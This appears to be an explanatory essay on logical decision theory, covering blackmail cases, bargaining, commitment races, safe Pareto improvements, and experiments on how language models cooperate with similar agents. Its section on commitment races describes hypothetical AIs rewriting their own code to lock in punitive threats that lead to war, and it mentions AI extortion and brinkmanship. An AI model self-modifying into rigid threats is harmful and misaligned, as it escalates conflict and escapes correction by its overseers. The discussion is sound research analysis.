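A CDT agent can also deter blackmailers if she has the right preferences. Schwarz points out that someone with enough pride would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit. Refusing then maximises her own utility, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves her alone. But her pride may also lead her to fight a reckless blackmailer and suffer great harm, whereas an FDT agent refuses only when a policy of refusing makes threats sufficiently less likely.

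### The termite letter

Paying the first blackmailer at least stops the program. In *XOR blackmail*, named after the logician's term for "exactly one of two", paying prevents nothing. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is honest and never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these statements holds:

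- She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. What happens depends on her policy and on the termites:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She pays if she gets the letter | No letter: −$1,000,000 | Letter: −$1,000 |
| She refuses if she gets the letter | Letter: −$1,000,000 | No letter: $0 |

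An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying means that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. But her payment has no effect on whether she has termites, and the table shows that a policy of paying never saves her money. It costs her an extra (1 − *p*) × $1,000 on average, where *p* is the probability of termites.

The extra cost can be much larger. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, a trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter's sender asks for $100 million. On average, a program that refuses loses $600,000 and one that pays loses $100.2 million.

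The case is a better argument against EDT than the smoking lesion because the tickle defence doesn't help. An EDT agent who knows her own desires perfectly, and even expects to pay, still pays. She avoids paying only if she is already certain that she will refuse, because she then can't condition on paying. The case isn't fatal to every version of EDT, although *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents it as fatal. An EDT agent who chose her policy before any letter came would refuse, because her policy at that point is no evidence about termites. The agent who pays goes wrong by conditioning on her act after she has updated on the letter.

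CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each receives the letter, refuses and finds termites. The CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. A perfect predictor would then have made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks that if her procedure had returned "pay", she would still have had termites but the letter would never have come.

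### Dividing ten dollars

Refusing can also be a way to get more. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives two people $10 to divide, and they play only once. The proposer offers the responder a share. If she accepts, they split the money that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything.

A CDT or EDT responder accepts $1 because the alternative is nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers $1. According to Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an LDT responder facing a CDT proposer who can predict her refuses anything below $9, so the proposer offers $9. In this case the LDT agent resembles the blackmailer, with the CDT agent as the victim.

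Two LDT agents can't both get $9. If a proposer gave in to everyone who demanded $9, every responder would have a reason to demand it. According to Arbital, nobody has derived a solution for this case from the theory, but Yudkowsky has made an informal suggestion. Under his suggestion, a responder who thinks $5 each is fair always accepts $5 or more. She sometimes accepts a lower offer, but rarely enough that the proposer does no better on average than by offering $5.

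For example, a proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if the responder accepts. If she accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 a fair offer would bring. For an offer of *q* dollars, Arbital's formula for the probability is (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01, where the exponent is slightly above 1 so that an unfair offer earns the proposer slightly less than a fair one. The table compares this policy with how people behaved in one experiment.

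| Offer | LDT responder accepts | Proposer expects | People accept | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

Two people might disagree slightly about what is fair, so the responder doesn't refuse every offer below $5. If one thought the fair amount was $5 and the other $4.99, a strict rule would leave them both with nothing. The gentler policy still wastes money, since an offer of $4 is refused about 17% of the time. Some waste may be unavoidable, because Armstrong proved earlier that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste and give agents no reason to lie about what they want.

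People punish low offers more harshly than this policy does. But they are much more willing to accept $2 when they know the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more. An LDT responder would accept it too, because no policy of hers could have brought a better offer. Human behaviour therefore looks somewhat like LDT, though people may simply be judging whether the proposer meant to be unfair.

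The policy works only if the proposer can forecast how likely this particular responder is to accept each offer. If the proposer chose $4 without any such forecast, refusing it just costs the responder $4. The policy can also fail if the proposer knows only what responders are like on average. In Arbital's example, responders accept $3 with a probability of 70%, so offering $3 is worth $4.90 to the proposer, less than the $5 from an even split. But if more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts $3 with a probability of 90%, offering $3 to everyone is worth more than $5. The stricter responders then get low offers too, because the proposer can't tell them from the doves.

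A proposer can use the same method. Against a responder who accepts only $9, the proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. The responder then expects at most $4.95 and gains nothing by being stubborn. Arbital makes an exception for stubbornness that nobody designed. For example, a farmer shouldn't refuse a harvest because the field yielded an unfair amount. As with the reckless blackmailer, resisting makes sense only if the other side's behaviour depends on whether people resist.

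The $5 is itself an assumption. It seems natural when two people are in similar positions, but LDT doesn't require it, and real bargains are rarely so symmetric.

### Racing to commit

Two agents may each want to set a policy that the other has to work around. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

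The outcome of such a race depends on what each agent knows when it commits, which may not follow the order of events in time. An agent that chooses purely by consequences tends to yield to any commitment it has learned about, so it has a reason to commit before it learns much about the others, even though they would all do better if everyone thought for longer first.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

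The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable ideas of fairness, but they can give quite different splits. Suppose there is $10 to divide and the second agent has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each agent $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets $6.67 and the second $3.33. If each agent has committed to the rule that favours it, their demands add up to $11.67.

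An LDT agent need not yield to a commitment that someone made in order to exploit it. But it still needs a policy about which commitments to resist, and another LDT agent may have a conflicting policy. Becoming updateless can also be part of the race, because Kokotajlo notes that it is like making many commitments at once. The agent has to decide how long to think before committing, just as it did when Omega bet on a digit of π.

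Two FairBots could escape a similar circle because mutual cooperation was the obvious outcome for both to aim for. Bargainers, however, have many possible agreements and disagree about which is best. An agent can use LDT to work out how to respond to a given policy, but not which policy to expect from another LDT agent.

Kokotajlo argues that clever AI agents could make this mistake even though costly fights are fairly rare among people. He says an AI could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by altering its code, and would face pressure to commit early, before it has had time to become wise. He is not certain that the problem is a big one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can support cooperation but also extortion and brinkmanship.

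In April 2025, a post titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could resist another agent's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the weaker claim that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Yudkowsky's ultimatum policy has a similar merit, because small disagreements rarely ruin the deal, though large ones still often do. For example, a responder who thinks $5 is fair accepts an offer of $4.90 about 98% of the time.

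### Making a clash less costly

Agents who can't agree on who should win may still be able to agree on a less destructive way to fight. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who can claim the desert with an army or use the army only for defence. If both representatives claim it, the countries fight a devastating war.

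A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is *safe* if this holds however the representatives would have played the original game. Here, both countries can tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and send only a political leader to make any claim. They can also have the representatives treat a clash between leaders as being as bad as war, for example by setting their pay accordingly. In each cell, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

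| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives act on | What the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland claims it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia claims it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same claims. For the countries, the only change is that a clash now gives each of them 1 instead of −3. If the representatives play the game's symmetric equilibrium, each claims the desert with a probability of one quarter. War would then have broken out one time in 16, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Neither country needs to know these probabilities to see that the change is worth making.

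The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, much as CliqueBot does, because when an army meets only a leader, the army's side gains 5 and the other side loses 5. A country that expects clashes to be harmless might also appoint a more aggressive representative, which would give the other country less reason to agree.

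Also, not everyone can change what a representative wants, or check that someone else has done so. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore studies commitments that others can verify after the game. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In its version of Chicken, if one player dares and the other swerves, the darer gets 5 and the other gets 1. Both get 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each player 3 on average, but if each expects the other to swerve, both think they can get 5 without the toss.

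Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players each write "dare" or "swerve" and agree beforehand what they will do for each pair of answers. The second player has a third move, conceding, which she would never choose on her own because it gives her 0 and the first player 8. If only one of them writes "dare", she concedes and they split the 8, with 5 going to the player who wrote "dare" and 3 to the other. If both write "swerve", they get 4 each.

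If both players write "dare", they get −2 each on average. They could avoid this loss, but the game on paper has to keep the structure of the original because they might otherwise play it differently. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players should write down whatever they would have done in the original game. To produce the −2, they have to carry out the −9 clash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. In tests on randomly generated games, safe improvements were substantially more common and larger when payments were allowed than with earlier methods.

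DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider players who do have beliefs about one another and who submit programs that can read each other's code. If the programs' demands clash, the programs can renegotiate before carrying out their threats. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that renegotiates, and nobody ends up worse off than if she had given in completely. For the two countries, that would mean getting at least 0 instead of the −3 they would get from a war.

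All of these remedies limit the damage from a clash, but none of them determines who should get the desert. Only agents that have not already committed themselves too rigidly can use them. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for testing whether AI models act or reason in ways that would rule out safe Pareto improvements.

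## Does following logical decision theory leave an agent better off?

In many of the cases so far, LDT agents end up better off. They find the million in box B, get a lift out of the desert and receive fewer threats. Yudkowsky and Soares say their main argument for FDT is that it performs better than its rivals. Philosophers were already debating this kind of reasoning, known as "Why ain'cha rich?", before LDT existed.

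### The argument from wealth

Suppose 1,000 people who always take one box and 1,000 who always take both face Newcomb's predictor, which is right 99% of the time. The one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and the two-boxers with $11,000. If everyone wanted money, it seems odd to call the two-boxers the rational group.

Causal decision theorists answer that the averages compare people who had different opportunities. About 990 of the one-boxers found box B full, but only about 10 of the two-boxers did. The two-boxers always got $1,000 more than one-boxers whose box B held the same amount. On this view, the two-boxers took all the money available to them, and the predictor had rewarded the one-boxers in advance for being irrational.

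Schwarz similarly says that in blackmail and the transparent boxes, a CDT agent does better than an FDT agent in any given situation, but FDT agents tend to get into better situations. Both comparisons are accurate, so the dispute is about which one matters.

Yudkowsky and Soares object when causal theorists argue against a new decision theory by saying that a problem "rewards irrationality", because whether the new theory is irrational is the point in dispute. That explanation is fair when we already know that a rule is bad. For example, *alphabetical decision theory* would have an agent pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward only the people who follow this rule and make them rich, but nobody would conclude that the rule is good, because it leads to terrible choices almost everywhere else.

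This is right but incomplete, because critics do have independent complaints about FDT, including its advice in Bomb. Anyone convinced by those complaints can use them to explain away FDT's winnings, just as Yudkowsky and Soares explain away the alphabetical theory's.

### Fair problems

No decision theory can win everywhere, since someone could always punish people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand, including what she would do in situations that don't come up. A problem is unfair if a predictor scans her brain and fines her for following CDT. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor fills the box for anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no intuitively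 fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

They also admit that they can't define fairness exactly. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who does what the copy does. The FDT agent always loses this game, while a CDT agent might win. The game seems to meet the condition, because the punishment depends only on what people do, but it is clearly unfair to the FDT agent. A better comparison would have the CDT agent face someone who punishes whatever a copy of her does. Nobody has a general method for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching one that is unfair to another.

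Schwarz's more basic objection is that "depends on her behaviour" is ambiguous. A causal theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control, so the problem isn't fair. If "depends" means that her act is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better. FDT does best on a third reading, which Schwarz calls peculiar and tailored to FDT. Bentham's Bulldog likewise complains that each theory is best at getting the kind of utility it counts.

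Bentham's Bulldog goes further and says that EDT agents do better than FDT agents in the smoking lesion case, because they rarely smoke and non-smokers are healthier. This seems to be a mistake, because people who abstain because of a theory are no less likely to have the lesion, unless the lesion also affects which theory people adopt. A group of EDT agents would get cancer as often as anyone else and miss the pleasure of smoking.

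Abram Demski, who works on decision theory in the same tradition as Yudkowsky and Soares, suggested judging a policy by its expected value before the agent observes anything, under the probabilities that define the problem. This measure doesn't involve fairness. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he says that UDT gets the most utility in this sense. He adds that anyone who poses a problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it, and should judge them on that whole process. For Bomb, this would include all the cases in which the agent finds no bomb.

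MacAskill thought this measure gave silly results. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Your earlier probabilities favour avocado. Demski replies that, by those same probabilities, tasting both and then choosing the one you prefer is a better policy than simply choosing avocado. This answers the example and makes the measure clear, at least for a single agent whose possible situations can all be listed in advance. But UDT is defined as choosing the policy that scores highest on this measure, so a causal theorist has no reason to accept it as a neutral test.

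### Acts, dispositions and programs

"Which theory does best?" can mean which act is rational, which disposition is good to have, or which program someone should build. MacAskill and other critics think the argument from wealth treats these as one question.

MacAskill uses chess to explain the difference between a standard for judging acts and a method for choosing them. The standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a theory could be the correct standard without being a good method. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as standards and thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that FDT is a good method, in which case the theories aren't direct rivals.

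Yudkowsky and Soares suggest it would be strange to hope that a beloved daughter follows FDT while believing that some other theory is correct. MacAskill answers that what to hope for depends on the world she will live in. If people burned FDT followers at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He also says that the best method for a real person or machine would look like none of these theories, because neither could do the theories' calculations at every moment.

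His own suggestion is *global CDT*, which evaluates acts, characters and rules by what they cause. If other people can tell what an agent is like and treat her accordingly, a cooperator can be the right sort of person to be even though defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act. This accounts for much of the appeal of keeping promises and resisting threats. But it gives her no reason to be a cooperator in a single game against a twin who can't observe her, because becoming one would only cause her a loss.

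Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime has reason to consider which situations it will get into. But, as with the proud blackmail victim, he would rather change what the agent cares about than how it decides. Suppose a CDT agent values her twin's money as much as her own. If the twin cooperates, they get $2,000,000 in total if she cooperates and $1,001,000 if she defects. If the twin defects, they get $1,001,000 if she cooperates and $2,000 if she defects. Cooperating is better either way, so CDT recommends it.

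This agent would also cooperate with a selfish stranger who was certain to defect, and would still take both of Newcomb's boxes. Schwarz doesn't mind that she takes both boxes, since he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to become common as computer programs deal with one another, because programs are easier to copy and predict than people.

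### What would a CDT agent turn herself into?

A CDT agent who can alter her own program faces the engineer's question herself. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that she would rewrite her code to stop following CDT in Newcomb's problem, but would take both boxes if she met the problem before making the change. The agent she would become still differs from an LDT agent, so her willingness to change doesn't mean that she agrees with LDT.

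Suppose one predictor scans a causal decision theorist's brain on Sunday, she rewrites herself on Monday, and another predictor scans her on Tuesday. She will play Newcomb's game with both later in the week. If she makes herself take one box in the second game, the second predictor will expect it, and her average winnings from that game will rise from $11,000 to $990,000. Doing the same for the first game would cost her $1,000, because it can't change Sunday's scan. So she rewrites herself to take one box from the second predictor and both from the first, whereas an FDT agent takes one box from each.

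Even a forecast made after her rewrite could be unaffected by it. For example, a predictor might make its forecast on Wednesday using only Sunday's scan. Similarly, if someone copied her on Sunday, she wouldn't make herself cooperate with the copy unless it could detect the change. The copy would reason the same way, and the two would permanently defect against each other.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, an FDT agent never wants to rewrite herself in a fair problem. This is attractive in a program that can edit its own code. But causal theorists can reply, as before, that their advice changes because only a commitment made before the scan can cause the money to be there. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who argue against CDT, say that most decision theorists don't consider this change a compelling objection to CDT.

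### A bet that CDT agents accept

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, look for a case in which a CDT agent loses money it could have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing the $3. Buyers therefore lose an average of 25 cents (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), so EDT and LDT agents don't buy.

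A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. She expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so she buys it. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

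In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The CDT agent expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so the agent pays. This guarantees a loss of 20 cents, though the agent could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and many of them consider vulnerability to one a sign of irrationality. The seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so, unlike in Newcomb's problem, nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain why the agent's judgement changes.

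The usual causal defence is harder to use here, since everyone can walk away with what they brought. But a buyer who declines has probably left $3 in each box, so a causal theorist can still say that she missed an easy profit of $2.

The buyer could also protect herself by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, but a deterministic program whose code the seller knows can't do this. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a seller who can see the buyer toss a coin could respond by emptying both boxes. Even a seller who predicts correctly only 55% of the time can profit by putting $2.10 in one box. The CDT agent then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average.

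Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT recommends buying. In the version of CDT he prefers, an act is rational only if it still looks best once the agent expects to do it. Buying fails this test because she then expects the box she buys to be empty, and declining fails because she then expects both boxes to be full. She should stay undecided, and if the seller can't predict how her indecision will end, she makes a profit on average. If the seller can predict it, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that declining is then intuitively better than buying, but could understand someone who said that rationality doesn't determine what she should do.

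This blocks the Dutch book, but it has a serious drawback. A theory of rational choice should be able to tell a shopper whether to spend a dollar on a box that is probably empty. Other repairs may be possible. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, appeals to risk aversion in a similar case that offers a safe third option, but accepts that it can't solve all of CDT's problems. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a cautious agent who judges each option by the worst of several probability estimates. She would decline to buy a box but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So the bet is strong evidence against ordinary CDT, but it gives no reason to prefer LDT to EDT or to a more careful causal theory.

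### Letting the theories compete

One can also let agents with different theories compete and see which kind spreads. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated 10,000 agents playing one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. If both players cooperated, each got 7 points, and if both defected, each got 4. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. A third of the agents followed FDT, a third always cooperated and a third always defected, which is how Topper models CDT. Before each game, each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time.

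With these numbers, FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. The table shows each type's average score against each opponent in the first generation, calculated from Topper's payoffs.

| | Against CDT | Against cooperators | Against FDT | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| CDT | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cooperators | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

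FDT agents did slightly worse than CDT agents against the other two types, because a wrong signal sometimes led them to cooperate with an agent unlike them. They more than made up for this when they met one another. In each generation, the agents played 100 rounds, then 1% died and 1% reproduced. High scorers were more likely to reproduce, and low scorers were more likely to die. FDT agents dominated the population within 750 generations.

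The advantage depends on how accurate the signal is. At an accuracy of about 60% or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. About 65% was enough for them to take over eventually. They also took over when they started as 10% of the population, but only if random mutations occasionally changed an agent's type.

FDT also did better than CDT in Topper's other games. With transparent boxes, a 99% accurate predictor and prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, an FDT agent averages 9,910 and a CDT agent 1,100, and FDT spread very quickly. In a game of guessing two thirds of the average guess, the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper had the CDT agents leave one another out of their estimates, and he accepts that this is a shallow model of their reasoning.

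The prisoner's dilemma result has a more serious weakness. The signal identifies an agent's type, not what she is about to do, so the FDT agents benefit from others recognising their decision theory. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares call unfair. Suppose a mutant sent the FDT signal but always defected. Against FDT agents it would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points, more than the 6.7 they get from each other, and it would spread at their expense. Topper's population has no such mutants. The simulation shows that agents who can reliably recognise their own kind do well by cooperating, which causal theorists can accept.

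### Choosing a theory for everyone

In a 2026 paper, Sjölander complains that decision theorists say one theory beats another without saying what measure they are using. He separates an agent's beliefs from the facts about her population, and judges theories from the position of a policymaker who can teach everybody the same one. On this measure, the best theory is the one that would give the population the highest average utility.

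Under certain assumptions, the best performer is a new theory, *personal decision theory*, under which each agent maximises her own expected utility instead of the average for people in general. Suppose smoking would make 70% of people better off and 30% worse off. In Sjölander's version of CDT, agents consider the average effect, so everyone smokes and 30% end up worse off. Under personal decision theory, only the 70% who benefit smoke.

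Sjölander proves that no theory can beat this one if the agents' models are correct and the theory they follow affects their utility only through what they do. But a correct personal model means that each agent knows exactly what she would get from each act. Agents who know this unsurprisingly do better than agents who know only averages, and many causal theorists would say that CDT already tells an agent to use what she knows about herself.

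The other assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may respond to the theory that people have learned. Personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes there, as CDT does. Sjölander shows that one-boxing does better if teaching it raises the chance of a one-box forecast by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the increase must be more than 0.1 percentage points. He doesn't evaluate FDT, but he assumes that theories with the same advice lead to the same forecasts, so FDT would do as well as EDT.

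His measure therefore favours LDT's advice in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor is even slightly sensitive to how people have learned to decide. A causal theorist can accept this, since teaching people to take one box *causes* the predictor to fill more boxes, and still take both boxes herself.

### Who accepts the theory?

Most supporters of LDT are AI safety researchers or members of the overlapping community around LessWrong. Few academic decision theorists seem to accept it. Bentham's Bulldog first wrote that only one adopts FDT, meaning Levinstein, who wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares. According to a later correction, Levinstein does not hold the theory, which brought the count to zero. This count is a blogger's impression, not a survey, and it omits Armstrong, the published decision theorist who proposed pragmatic FDT.

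Supporters differ in how confident they are. One online discussion is titled *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*. A commenter there shares a summary of researchers' views that the language model Claude compiled. The summary quotes Wei Dai as "really not sure" that UDT is even on the right track. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that they don't know whether FDT is the best possible theory, or what "best" would formally mean.

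Academic philosophers have written about the subject. *Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, and several philosophers had proposed related theories earlier. In his referee's report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, Schwarz complained that they didn't discuss two of these, Gauthier's theory and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" theory. He recommended that they revise and resubmit the paper, but the editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after an earlier round of revisions. Schwarz says the main reason was that the presentation wasn't clear and accurate enough, and that his own disagreement with the theory was no reason to reject the paper.

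Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should distrust a view that nearly all the experts reject after considering it at length. This argument is somewhat persuasive, especially since the experts' objections are specific and several remain unanswered. But few of the experts have published detailed discussions of FDT. MacAskill, who wrote one of the best-known discussions, says it is sloppier than a philosophy paper and that he is not much of a decision theorist.

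Philosophers mostly ask what it is rational to do in a given situation, and their rejection of LDT is most informative about that question. AI researchers more often ask how to design an agent that others will copy and predict, and they judge a design partly by the situations it leads the agent into. This difference explains only some of the disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a theory of rational choice. Even an engineer who preferred FDT could not fully program it without an account of logical counterfactuals, which is still missing.

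## How do present AI models reason about agents like themselves?

Two AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma may be running the same language model, whereas two people can only guess how alike they are. Developers build many agents on a few models because users want one of the most capable, and rival companies train their models on overlapping data. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that even models from different companies make similar errors and strategic choices. Such agents already interact in markets, automated bidding and social networks.

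Exact copies are still rare, because two agents must have the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions to count as exact copies. Most pairs will be partly alike, and logical decision theory (LDT) handles that case least well. But developers can at least observe how models behave when they deal with agents partly like themselves.

### Skill and attitude

A model that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may be following causal decision theory (CDT), or it may have misunderstood the problem. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that helps distinguish these cases. Some questions test skill and have answers that all decision theorists accept, such as what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends in the standard Newcomb's problem. Others test attitudes on which decision theorists disagree,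 such as whether to follow that recommendation.

Models with higher skill scores tended to give answers more favourable to EDT. Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, according to Kundu and colleagues, who quote the model's system card (the test report released with it). The tables of contents in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) list no section on decision theory.

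Besides reasoning ability, more capable models differ from weaker ones in their training data and in how their developers trained them to answer. Either of these other differences could change their attitudes toward EDT, so the fact that more capable models favor it more does not show that better reasoners discover that EDT is right.

Some attitude questions also measure more than decision theory. In a comment on the blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Cooper gives an example she calls confounded. An AI assistant notices that a user's program will train an agent to act more in line with CDT than with EDT. Must the assistant warn the user? Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But a model that favoured EDT might also answer "No" if it thought the user wouldn't care.

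### Playing a partner of stated similarity

A model may act differently in a game than its questionnaire answers suggest. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length first. The paper also cites earlier findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. These results are compatible with the trend towards EDT, because an EDT agent also defects against a stranger whose choice has no connection with its own.

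Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a score for how similar the other agent's reasoning and conclusions were to its own on the same strategic problem. They varied this score from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They also told the model that the other agent was trying to maximise its own points and had seen the same information. They collected ten samples for each decision.

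| Models | With no mention of similarity | As the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Defect | Switch sharply to full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Defect | Shift gradually, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Reaches full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates at most 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, then falls to 0% |
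| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two moves | Cooperates slightly more often |

Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-4o, from 2024, was the only model that did not defect almost every time when the prompt left out similarity. With only ten samples, an observed rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points if each sample is one move or the other, so small differences between neighbouring scores mean little. But the change from no cooperation to full cooperation is far too large to be chance.

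Kundu and colleagues also had another model check the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every score, and concern for the two players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Reasoning in the style of Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the responses. So the models apparently cooperated because they judged it to be in their own interest, much as an LDT or EDT agent would.

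In one sample at 100% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that defecting is dominant, that an identical reasoner will notice this too, and that both will therefore defect. GPT 5.4 mini reasoned similarly. Lewis took the same position on replicas. An FDT agent also accepts that both players will reach the same conclusion, but treats this as a reason to cooperate.

Haiku's peak at 80% may have a simple explanation. In one response at that score, it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4. These are the values in the matching model, where a partner who doesn't make the same move makes the *opposite* one:

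Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Under that model, cooperating is better only above 75%, and 80% is the first score in the experiment above that threshold. At higher scores, Haiku may have given more weight to both players seeing that defecting is dominant. This is a guess from a few samples, and small changes to the prompt greatly altered Haiku's behaviour. When Kundu and colleagues told it which test the score supposedly came from, its cooperation rose steadily and stayed generally high from 60% upwards. When they described the same information as a percentage *difference* between the players, it always defected.

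Most AI models that calculated an expected value assumed that a dissimilar partner would reason independently and defect. This is the shared-procedure model, in which the score is the probability that the partner decides in the same way as the agent.

### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues capture this reasoning with a *similarity equilibrium*, which they define for symmetric games, where the players have the same options and payoffs. Suppose everyone currently follows the strategy *s*, and a player considers switching to *s′*. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, she assumes that the others will stay with *s*. In a similarity equilibrium, she assumes that if she switches, each of the others will switch to *s′* with probability *b* and otherwise stay with *s*. The strategy *s* is a similarity equilibrium if, under this assumption, no switch would make her better off.

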